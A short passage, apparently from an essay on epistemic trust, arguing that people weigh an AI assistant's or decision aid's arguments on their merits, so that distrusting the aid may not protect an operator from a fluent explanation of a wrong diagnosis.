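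A better explanation is that the participants relied on the assistant's arguments. The assistant defended its answer in conversation, and in a later experiment such conversations were much more persuasive than a bare statement of the answer. People can find an argument convincing whatever they think of its source. Like Evelyn's listeners in Keren's example, these participants would be weighing evidence instead of taking the assistant's word, so they wouldn't need to trust it.

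Correcting an operator's beliefs about an aid may therefore not be enough to protect her. She may know that the aid is usually wrong about pumps, and so discount an unexplained diagnosis of "pump failure". But if the aid also gives a fluent explanation of why the pump must have failed, she may judge the explanation on its merits. Her low opinion of the aid will then protect her only if she remembers that it could have produced an equally convincing explanation for a wrong diagnosis.
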